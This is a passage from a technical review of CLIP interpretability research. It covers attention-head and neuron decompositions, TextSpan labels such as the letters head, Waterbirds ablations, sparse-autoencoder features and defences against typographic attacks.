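Here z₀ is the starting value of the class token, aₗ and mₗ are what the attention step and the MLP in layer *l* add to it, and the matrix P projects the result into the space shared with text. The attention step is itself a sum over heads and positions. If α is the attention weight and the matrix W turns a token z into its value vector, the contribution of position *i* through head *h* in layer *l* is

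c(i,l,h) = P · α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l−1).

Summing these vectors over all positions, layers and heads gives the attention layers' total contribution to the embedding. Summing over positions alone gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one vector per position.

The model also normalises the class token before the projection. It subtracts the average of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This isn't linear, because the average and standard deviation depend on the whole token. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore run the picture through the model, record its average and standard deviation at this step, and treat them as constants. The normalisation then becomes a scaling, which they absorb into P, and a shift, which they divide equally among the contributions.

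Each c(i,l,h) has as many entries as a text embedding, so we can take its dot product with a label's embedding. Adding these dot products to those of the other terms, then dividing by the length of the image embedding, gives the label's score. This length is the same for every label. A head's dot product with "iPod" is therefore its exact contribution to the "iPod" score before this division. It is less certain that the head's output has the same meaning as the closest phrase, because CLIP's training compares captions only with whole image embeddings.

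### Direct effects and mean-ablation

A component's direct effect is what it adds directly to the final embedding. This excludes its indirect effects, which occur when later layers use its output.

Gandelsman and colleagues measure direct effects by mean-ablation. They replace a component's contribution to the image representation with its average over the ImageNet validation pictures and count how many classifications become wrong. This keeps whatever the component adds to every picture and removes only what differs between pictures. Later layers still receive the component's original output, so its indirect effects remain.

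Suppose a note on an apple makes CLIP score "iPod" 0.04 higher than "apple". One head contributes +0.05 to this gap, the other heads contribute −0.02, and the rest of the model contributes +0.01. Mean-ablation replaces the first head's contribution with its average over many pictures. If that average is 0.005, the gap becomes 0.005 − 0.02 + 0.01 = −0.005, and CLIP picks "apple" again.

The team first tested large groups of components in three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. For the last column, the team also removed what the heads copy from the class token.

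| Model | Complete | Without MLP contributions | Also without the class token's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Removing the direct effects of all the MLPs lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Accuracy also barely changed when the team replaced the contributions of every attention layer except the last four, but it fell drastically when they replaced those as well. In ViT-L/14, the last four of the 24 layers contain 64 heads, and the rest of the analysis covers only these heads.

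Some other vision transformers rely less on their last layers than CLIP does. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) removed layers from six networks, starting with the last. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy quickly fell to zero. Networks trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half their layers, which suggests that they store the same useful information in many places.

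### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe a head, looks for a short list of phrases that accounts for most of the variation in the head's output. It works as follows:

1. Run many pictures through the model and collect the head's contribution for each.
2. Embed a large pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
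3. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and from all the descriptions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

In a simple example, a head has two-dimensional outputs. After subtracting the average, its outputs for four pictures are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three descriptions: "letter" with the direction (1, 0), "colour" with (0, 1), and a mixture of the two with (0.8, 0.6).

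| Description | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance in round 1 | Direction after removing "letter" | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 4.5 | – | – |
| colour | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| mixture | 2.4, −2.4, 0.6, −0.6 | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

TextSpan chooses "letter" first. Removing that direction turns the first two outputs into (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. TextSpan then chooses "colour" second. The mixture had six times the variance of "colour" in the first round, but most of that variance came from "letter". The rest of the mixture points the same way as "colour" but is shorter, and TextSpan doesn't rescale it to its original length. A description that mostly repeats an earlier choice is therefore less likely to be chosen.

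Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, proved that TextSpan makes the same choices as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an older, standard signal-processing algorithm, if both use the same pool of descriptions and the same selection rule. Both algorithms are greedy, meaning they take the best description at each round and never reconsider it, so the final list may not be the best possible set.

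To check that the descriptions capture what matters, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 with its projection onto that head's 60 descriptions. They replaced everything else in the embedding with its mean. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% for the complete model to 72.77%.

This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems. A head in ViT-L/14 works with vectors of 64 numbers (the model's width of 1,024 divided among 16 heads) before its output enters the larger space, so its contributions vary in only about 64 dimensions. Almost any 60 different directions within those dimensions would preserve most of the output, whatever the phrases meant. The comparison with other pools is more informative. At every list length from 10 to 60, the descriptions gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors.

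### The letters head

The labels below are for heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. L22.H8 means head 8 in layer 22, counting from zero, so it is in the second-to-last layer.

| Head | Label | What the top five descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H8 | Letters | The letters V, F, D, T and X |
| L22.H11 | Colours | Charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop, black and white, red |
| L23.H10 | Counting | Six subjects, four people, the numbers 3, 10 and 15 |
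| L21.H11 | Places | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul |
| L22.H1 | Shapes | An arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangular object, a sphere |

L22.H8 is an obvious candidate for explaining typographic attacks, because its direct contribution varies with letters and is added directly to the embedding that CLIP compares with the labels. However, its descriptions name single letters, while an attack uses words. A head that only detected writing couldn't make CLIP favour "iPod" over "pizza".

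Two results suggest that the head does more than detect writing. The first is that letters filled the four places after "letter V" in TextSpan's list. Descriptions of different letters probably have similar embeddings, so once TextSpan has removed "letter V", little should remain of "letter F". If the head's output varied only with the presence of writing, the remaining letters would be no more likely than other descriptions to come next. The second result comes from Basile and colleagues' 2024 paper, which looked for descriptions of a head's principal components one at a time. The first component of L22.H8 alone gave nearly the same descriptions as TextSpan did for the whole head, and the second component, which is at right angles to the first, also matched descriptions of letters. The head therefore seems to vary with letters in at least two separate ways, though neither result shows that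 it distinguishes one word from another.

The pool of descriptions limits what any label can express. Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general descriptions of images, looked at the first results, and asked for more examples of the patterns they found, including more colours and more letters. This produced 3,498 sentences. Letters had already turned up in the first results, so enlarging the pool didn't create the letters head, but it may have made the head's list look purer. If the pool had contained written brand names and common nouns, L22.H8 might have received a list of words instead.

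Letters also appear in the top five descriptions of other heads. L23.H11, in the last layer, has the letters N and J, along with a fin, an unusual angle and "Serendipitous discovery". L20.H5, L20.H9 and L21.H4 each have one letter among unrelated descriptions. A single letter may be noise, or it may mean that several heads carry some information about writing, in which case removing L22.H8 alone would leave part of the error.

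One way to check a head's text label is to measure how much each image position contributes to the head's output. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to L22.H13's output in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France". The same method could test whether the "iPod" part of the letters head's output comes from the patches with the note. But by layer 22 a patch token can contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so the method shows where the head collects the information, which may not be where the writing is.

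### Removing location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used a different kind of misleading cue to test whether their labels help repair CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Models tend to rely on the background, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

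The team read the descriptions for every late head, marked the heads that seemed to be about places, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. In ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they removed ten random heads five times, and the best attempt reached 57.7%. In ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, against 52.3% for the best random attempt. In ViT-H/14, the largest of the three models, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, while removing random heads gave 37.0%.

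The results for each group suggest that the labels did not fail in ViT-H/14, despite the small gain. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation.

| Bird and background | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
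| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Removing the location heads cut the background's influence, measured as the difference between the two rows for the same kind of bird, roughly in half in both models. In ViT-H/14, the difference fell from 33 to 19 points for waterbirds and from 25 to 10 for landbirds. In ViT-L/14, it fell from 27 to 14 for waterbirds and from 47 to 22 for landbirds. ViT-H/14 also labels too many waterbirds as landbirds on any background, and removing location heads can't correct that.

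The experiment is a good model for a test with written words, but the team didn't test pictures with misleading words or remove the letters head. If a few heads supply most of the embedding's information about writing, removing them could work better than it did for places, which appear in many heads' descriptions.

### How much depends on the labels

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment of removing hand-labelled heads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L/14, and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H/14. The method worked again, though ViT-L/14 gained 17 points, compared with 25 in the first study. ViT-H/14 also started 13 points higher than in the first study, so details such as the wording of the labels probably matter a lot.

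They object that labelling heads by hand takes a lot of work and is often inconclusive. Their own method, which doesn't need descriptions, uses pictures in which the bird and the background conflict. It finds the head that contributes most to the correct label over the wrong one in each picture, then compares the results for correctly and wrongly classified pictures. The method then removes the heads that stand out among the errors and strengthens those that favour the right bird. With both steps, ViT-L/14 reached 74.6%. Removal alone improved on the original model but contributed less than the strengthening.

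Removing hand-labelled heads also lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with 45 ImageNet categories and misleading backgrounds. Accuracy fell in all three models, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14. A head labelled "location" may also carry information that helps identify the animal. Yeo and colleagues found that some heads represent the background itself, while others represent the association between a background and a kind of bird. Descriptions of places don't distinguish these two roles. Similarly, the label "letters" might not distinguish reading a word from linking that word to a class, and one would like to remove the link while keeping the ability to read.

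Many heads have no clear role. The list for L20.H12 includes film grain, an illustration, a beach sunset and the numbers 10 and 5. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a role only in combination.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that components of the vision transformers they studied often encoded several features, and that a feature often needed several components, so they scored every component for every feature. For location, they embedded words such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measured how closely a component's output followed the whole image embedding within the space spanned by those words. They then mean-ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, about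 twice the gain that Gandelsman and colleagues got with hand labels in the same architecture. Part of the difference may be due to the images, because Balasubramanian and colleagues remade the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds. The features they scored included colour, shape and fabric, but not writing.

### Do letter heads recur in other models?

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models. They labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest from these examples. Heads were easier to interpret in the larger models. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, at least three TextSpan descriptions fitted the label for 56% of heads, compared with 17% in the ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. Heads in the larger model were also less likely to share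 a label with another head.

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), a follow-up study, lists labels for individual heads. It used three language models to check whether each of a head's top five descriptions fitted its label, and counted a description only if all three agreed. The table shows every listed head whose label clearly refers to writing.

| Model | Head and label | Descriptions that fit |
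|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | L22.H8 "Letters" | 5 of 5 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | L11.H11 "Letters" | 3 of 5 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | L8.H8 "Text" | 3 of 5 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | L11.H8 "Word" | 0 or 1 of 5 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | none listed | – |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | none listed | – |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | none listed | – |

Only two of the six models have a head whose descriptions mostly concern writing, and both were trained on LAION-2B. In ViT-B/16, the descriptions for the "Letters" head include J, K and C, but also a swirling eddy and an awe-inspiring sky.

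The lists leave out heads with a score of 2 or 4, which are 36% to 48% of the heads in each model. The counting head L23.H10 is missing for this reason, so the other models could have letter heads that the lists don't show. Still, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 make far more errors on the handwritten SCAM photographs than the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16, which has two listed heads for writing. A model can evidently make these errors without a clearly labelled letters head.

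The shares of heads scoring 3, 4 and 5 in the 2025 study add up to 77% for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, whereas the 2024 study found at least three fitting descriptions for 17% of that model's heads. People judged the fit in 2024, and language models did in 2025. One of the 2025 researchers checked 100 descriptions from three of the CLIP models and mostly agreed with the language models, so the difference may come more from the labels than from who judged them. Some heads received perfect scores for labels such as "Descriptions" and "Visual", which would fit almost any image description. A perfect score means more for L22.H8, because its label, "Letters", is much narrower.

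Some labels also predict which ability a model loses when the labelled heads are switched off. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the location heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, its accuracy at naming the country shown in a photograph fell from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. They didn't run the same test for letters, and they switched off L22.H8 only together with 20 other heads.

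There is better evidence that CLIP relies heavily on a few heads to read digits. Basile and colleagues (2024) found that the counting head L23.H10 is highly active on both MNIST's handwritten digits and SVHN's house numbers. They also kept only 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, about 19 of 384, and set everything else in the embedding to zero. They chose the heads whose output best matched the full embedding along the directions of the digit names, which required no labelled pictures.

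| Parts of the embedding kept | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54% | 41% |
| All attention heads, without the MLPs | 41% | 41% |
| The chosen 5% of heads | 84% | 57% |
| A random 5% of heads | 25% | 24% |

The chosen heads recognize digits better alone than the complete model does, because the other components add variation unrelated to the digit. A typographic attack may be the reverse problem, in which heads that encode the word add variation unrelated to the object. However, different heads may encode digits and words.

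*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applied a method similar to TextSpan to LLaVA-NeXT, a chat model that passes the output of an image encoder to a language model. It studied the heads in the language model, using the model's own vocabulary as the pool. The 16 heads chosen for MNIST overlapped substantially with the 16 chosen for SVHN. Reversing the sign of either set's output also made the model much worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. For each of six datasets, reversing 32 random heads in the same layers harmed performance much less than reversing the 32 chosen ones. Reversing a head is a harsher test than removing it because a reversed head pushes the output in the opposite direction. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how much the model normally relies on those heads.

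These studies make it likely that several kinds of model concentrate some of their reading in a small number of heads. L22.H8 is limited evidence that such heads recur, because the studies that describe it analysed the same ViT-L/14 with the same or similar descriptions. A method that doesn't depend on a pool of descriptions would be a better check. Other researchers have looked for text-reading heads this way, by measuring how much of each head's attention falls on the part of the picture with the writing.

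### What direct effects leave out

L22.H8 can only copy what earlier layers have put into the tokens. Some earlier component must have combined strokes into letters, and perhaps letters into a word, before the head could pass the result to the class token. If that component writes only to the patch tokens, a decomposition into direct effects assigns it zero, because the model discards those tokens at the end. For the same reason, the small loss from removing the MLPs' direct effects doesn't show that the model can read without MLPs.

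An early head can also affect the label by changing what later heads attend to. If a head in layer 15 adds a little information about writing to the class token, the token's later queries change, and heads in layers 20 to 23 may put more weight on the note and copy more of the word. Mean-ablating only the early head's direct contribution would leave those later weights unchanged, so the head would appear to have little effect on the label.

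Removing a late head's direct contribution from the finished sum can also overstate the head's importance, because later layers can't respond to the loss. If researchers switch the head off while the model is running, another head might make up for it. Madasu and colleagues' pruning and the sign reversals in LLaVA-NeXT include such indirect effects because both take place during the run, but the pruning involved many heads at once and LLaVA-NeXT is a different kind of model. Decompositions into single neurons trace some of the indirect paths, from an MLP neuron through the later attention heads to the embedding.

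## Tracing single neurons and learned features to the output

Goh and colleagues studied multimodal neurons in the last layer of ResNets, where each neuron feeds almost directly into the embedding. In a vision transformer, the neurons are in the MLPs, and much of their output goes into patch tokens that the model later discards. To link one of these neurons to a label, researchers have to trace its output through the attention heads after it.

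### From a neuron through the later heads

An MLP neuron has one activation pᵢ for each token *i*, and it adds pᵢ times a fixed vector w to that token. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain why the usual ways of measuring a neuron's effect reveal little in CLIP. The neuron's direct effect, through the class token alone, is tiny because what the MLPs add there hardly changes from picture to picture. Switching the neuron off during a run isn't very informative either, because many neurons carry the same information and others make up for the loss.

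They therefore measured the second-order effect, the part of a neuron's output that reaches the embedding through the later attention heads:

φ = Σₕ (Σᵢ aₕᵢ pᵢ) P Vₕ w.

The first sum runs over all heads in later layers. The number aₕᵢ is the weight that head *h* gives token *i* when it writes to the class token, Vₕ is the matrix the head uses to copy information, and P projects the result into the space shared with text. Apart from normalisation, only the sum in brackets changes from picture to picture.

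Suppose a neuron responds both to apples and to the written word "apple", with an activation of 2 on a patch showing the fruit and 3 on a patch showing the writing. If a head gives these patches weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.8. The head passes on this sum in one fixed direction, and the fruit's share can't be recovered from the sum alone. Attention pooling in the ResNets mixes the contributions from the fruit and the writing in the same way.

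Most of the tests used OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Azuma and Matsui measured the intact model's ImageNet accuracy at 62.0%. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the same neurons' activations during the run, it fell only to 52.3%. They attributed the difference to self-repair by later layers. But the 29.6% figure comes from editing the finished sum of contributions to the output, so it measures how much of the useful information reached the output through second-order effects, not how the model would behave without the neurons.

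The effects were largest in layers 8 to 10 of the model's 12 (counting from zero), just before the attention steps that contribute most to the embedding. In a ViT-L/14, the effects were smaller and spread over more layers.

Single neurons are easier to study because each one's second-order effect matters for less than 2% of pictures and lies roughly along a single direction. Gandelsman and colleagues found this direction by taking the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects. Replacing every neuron's effect with its best fit along its direction barely changed accuracy. In layer 9, though, the direction explains only 48% of the variance. The remaining variance evidently matters little for ImageNet labels, but it could still reflect other differences, such as whether the neuron was responding to a word or an object.

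### Describing a neuron in words

A neuron's direction r lies in the space shared with text, so one can try to write it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ.

They used orthogonal matching pursuit, which, like TextSpan, picks the texts one at a time from a large pool but has only one vector to match. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet categories.

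The first four words for one neuron in layer 9 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures where that neuron has the largest effects show both cars and boats. Many neurons combine several subjects like this.

With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. This is weak evidence that the first few words describe the neuron, because that many well-chosen directions can approximate most vectors in a 512-dimensional space. The same limitation applies to TextSpan's 60 descriptions per head. The match between the words and the top pictures is better evidence, although few examples have been published.

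The top pictures all came from ImageNet, and the team didn't test the neurons on pictures of written names. Their results show that unrelated things can share a neuron in a vision transformer, as they do in the ResNets' "conjoined" neurons, but not that a thing and its written name share one.

### Misleading pictures built from shared neurons

If a neuron pushes the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a picture with the right collection of objects might push CLIP towards a label for something that isn't there. Gandelsman and colleagues turned this into an automatic attack. To get pictures of a horse that CLIP labels as an automobile, for example, they did the following:

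1. They subtracted the text embedding of "horse" from that of "automobile" and chose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions lined up best with the difference, in either sense.
2. They scored each common word by its weight in those neurons' descriptions, multiplied by how strongly each neuron favours "automobile" over "horse".
3. They removed synonyms of "automobile" and gave the top 25 words to a language model, which wrote descriptions of pictures containing a horse and as many of the other things as possible.
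4. An image generator made 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions.
5. The team removed pictures that contained an automobile or lacked a horse, and counted how many of the rest CLIP got wrong when choosing between the two labels.

They ran each test three times. The table gives the average number of successful pictures per 100 for this method and, for comparison, for three other ways of choosing the words.

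| True object → CLIP's label | Second-order effects | Words closest to the difference between labels | Effects of switching neurons off | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

These tests follow the same reasoning as the 2021 attack that used dollar signs to produce the label "piggy bank", but they include controls that the earlier attack lacked. Random neurons almost never worked, so the descriptions must contain information about what misleads CLIP. The neuron method's advantage over the closest words is clearest for dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the difference is uncertain because the standard deviations are large (4.5 for the neuron method and 2.9 for the closest words).

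As in 2021, nobody switched off the chosen neurons to see whether the misleading pictures would still cause errors, so the neurons may predict the errors without being needed for them. The misleading cues are mostly objects, so this is not a typographic attack. A few pictures may still have contained writing, because the instructions to the language model suggested showing a place as a sign with its name on it.

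### Neuron-head pairs in the ResNets

Bu and Gandelsman did the closest later work on the architecture in which Goh and colleagues discovered multimodal neurons. Their decomposition splits each last-layer neuron's contribution to the embedding by the pooling head it passes through. RN50x16 has 48 of these heads, so each neuron belongs to 48 neuron-head pairs.

Replacing each pair's contribution with its best single direction doesn't lower ImageNet accuracy, whereas doing the same for whole neurons lowers it by almost four points. The result for pairs is expected, because each pair has a fixed direction by construction.

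A more informative experiment tested which pairs matter. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions, kept the top 20% and replaced the rest with their averages. Accuracy fell by only about five points. When they kept just the top 10%, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher with pairs than with whole neurons. The top 20% is still a lot of pairs, almost ten for each neuron. As in the second-order work, they edited the final sum rather than a running model.

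A neuron-head pair can be easier to name than the neuron or the head alone. The top words for neuron 2384 are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond", and the top words for head 35 are "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". The top word for the pair is "routers", and its top pictures show routers. But another pair, whose pictures mostly show people, has "cnn" as its top word, followed by "cto" and "varsity" with negative weights.

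The text can also miss what makes a pair distinctive. The direction of the pair for butterfly clothing is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Bu and Gandelsman found narrower concepts like this by having ChatGPT compare pictures and then checking the results themselves. They found several for each of six neurons, but they chose those neurons at random from a group of thirty whose directions already matched an English word well.

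Many pairs still respond to unrelated things. The team measured how tightly the embeddings of each unit's top ten pictures cluster, and reported that many more pairs than neurons have tight clusters "by raw count". But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this would probably be true even if a typical pair's pictures clustered no more tightly than a typical neuron's.

Their method is well suited to comparing written words with objects, but they didn't make this comparison. One could give the model an image of the Spider-Man costume and then an image of the word "spider", and record which heads pass on the Spider-Man neuron's activity in each case. If the same heads pass it on in the same proportions, the word and the costume push the embedding in the same direction. If different heads attend to the writing, the neuron is shared but its effects on the label are partly separate.

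### Learned features

Neurons and pairs are fixed by the network's design, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained after CLIP, that rewrites an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

The directions vⱼ and the offset b are learned. Each activation aⱼ comes from a weighted sum of the entries of x, and is zero if that sum is negative. Training lowers the loss

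‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ),

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions or large activations. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest activations. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how training can determine whether an object and its name share a feature. The direction (1, 0) stands for a photographed dog and (0, 1) for the written word "dog". A picture with both has the vector (1.2, 1.6), so rebuilding it from these two features takes activations that add up to 2.8. If the dictionary also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single activation of 2 is enough. A combined feature is therefore worth learning only if dogs and the word often appear together in the training pictures.

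### Which features affect a label

A feature can be highly active without changing the label. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the final class tokens of several CLIP models, using ImageNet pictures. They estimated how much a feature contributes to a label's score y as its activation times the gradient,

R = a · ∂y/∂a,

which approximates the drop in y if the feature were set to zero. If x and v are the picture's and the feature's vectors in the shared space, and t is the label's text embedding, R is nearly proportional to

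a · [cos(v, t) − cos(x, t) · cos(v, x)].

An older method uses only cos(v, t), the similarity between the feature and the label. The second term is there because CLIP compares the angles between vectors, not their lengths. Suppose the label has a cosine of 0.20 with the feature and 0.25 with the picture. If the cosine between the feature and the picture is 0.4, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the feature raises the score. If that cosine is 0.9, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.025, and the feature slightly lowers the score.

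Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates by setting the top-ranked features to zero one at a time, and by adding them back to a representation with every feature off. Scores based on gradients were the most reliable overall. Ranking by activation alone did badly, and in the two larger models the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the label or worked against it. Recordings of what activates a unit, including those from 2021, therefore don't by themselves show that the unit contributes to the output.

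In ViT-L/14, the features with no close match in ImageNet's wider list of category names include ones for image captions, watermarks, the letter O or the digit 0, car logos and electronics brands. To find features that cause errors, the team looked in a ViT-B/16 for pictures that scored highly for a category they didn't belong to. They flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the category, and inspected the pictures by hand. They found 232 problems, 21 of which came from writing in the picture. Most of the others came from ambiguous words such as "crane" and from compound nouns. Text features can therefore mislead CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without a deliberate attack.

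In these 21 cases, longer labels made a real member of the category more likely to score higher than a misleading picture. Adding templates such as "an image of a" raised that probability by 0.06, using the full category description raised it by 0.07, and doing both raised it by 0.12, with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.04. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer label dilutes the effect of a short written word, but they didn't test this. Larger models also did better on the misleading pictures, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the ViT-B/16 because the team had collected the pictures by looking for its mistakes.

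To explain an error such as the apple's, one can use the same formula to compute each feature's contribution to the "iPod" score minus its contribution to the "apple" score.

### Changing features in a running model

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct tests in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on every layer of a ViT-B/32, using 49,152 features to represent vectors of 768 numbers. To test how a feature affects the output, they set its activation to a very high value at every position and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for a list of 5,000 words changed.

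The steerability score is based on squared changes in probability. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words, the score is *n* · (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which roughly means that it concentrates the probability on fewer than ten words. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) were steerable. About 100 moved practically all the probability onto one word, including a "dragon" feature. A feature named "apache" spread it over helicopter-related words.

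Joseph and colleagues conclude that features give much better control than neurons. A quarter of the last layer's features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of its neurons could reach only about 50. But the "neurons" seem to be the 768 entries of the residual stream, so a quarter of them is fewer than 200 units, compared with about 12,000 features. The neurons reached more words per unit, so the features' advantage comes from their larger number.

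Steering is a causal test, since the researchers change a feature and CLIP's answer changes. It doesn't show that the feature has the same effect at ordinary strengths, because the researchers set it to extreme values. They acknowledge that these values may put the model into states that no picture would produce.

For typographic attacks, they instead switched features off. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, printed misleading words on copies, and selected the last-layer features that were more active on average with the words than without. They then added features with similar directions to the selection, bringing the total to 495, about 1% of the dictionary. The table gives object accuracy in per cent with these features set to zero, next to the results for Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix.

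| Photographs with notes | No defence | Defense-Prefix | 495 features off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| PAINT | 63 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Disentangling | 54 | 83 | 79 | 88 |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues' method beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, and by a single point, although they describe the result as state of the art. On PAINT, a point is about one photograph. Their scores without a defence are higher than those Azuma and Matsui found for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the two teams probably used different weights or labels.

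The result is stronger causal evidence than the ranking because it shows that some of the error depends on these 495 features, while object recognition mostly doesn't. The team also used the same general method to try to remove the influence of backgrounds in the Waterbirds pictures. When they chose features without allowing any loss elsewhere, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Features for text may therefore be easier to isolate than features for backgrounds. The researchers checked that random features had little effect on Waterbirds, but they report no such check for written words.

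### One unit for object and word, or two?

The 2021 recordings suggest that the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name. Features learned by an autoencoder are often more specialised. Liu and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each attention head and describe two kinds of features. One kind responds to similar-looking pictures of an object. The other responds to writing on product labels, book covers, watermarks and plaques, whatever else the picture shows, and the letters are what raise its activation.

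Many of these text features distinguish between words rather than only detecting the presence of writing. When Liu and colleagues printed 100 different words on pictures, 69% of the text features in the last layer of a ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of their top ten pictures. In the late layers of a ViT-H/14, the share was between 49% and 78%. A feature could do this by spelling alone, without connecting the word to its meaning.

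In *Sparse CLIP*, by contrast, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found single features for "dog" and "cat" that are most strongly activated by a mix of pictures, including photographs, logos and the written word. They built sparsity into CLIP's training by making the embedding much longer (55,296 numbers for a ViT-L/14) and allowing no negative entries. Fewer than 1% of the entries are active for a typical picture, and ImageNet accuracy is 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

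Qin and colleagues also write that most features of autoencoders trained after CLIP are "unimodal", meaning that they respond either to pictures or to typed captions. A word on a photographed note counts as part of the picture, so a unimodal feature could still respond to both a picture of a dog and a picture of the written word "dog".

| Unit | Do object and written word share it? | Evidence that it affects the label |
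|---|---|---|
| Last-layer ResNet neuron | Yes, in many recordings | It predicts which words work as attacks |
| MLP neuron in a vision transformer | Not tested in the second-order work | It predicts misleading pictures, and edits to the final sum lower accuracy |
| Neuron-head pair | Not tested | Edits to the final sum lower accuracy |
| Autoencoder feature | Often separate | Switching off text features in a running model reduces errors |
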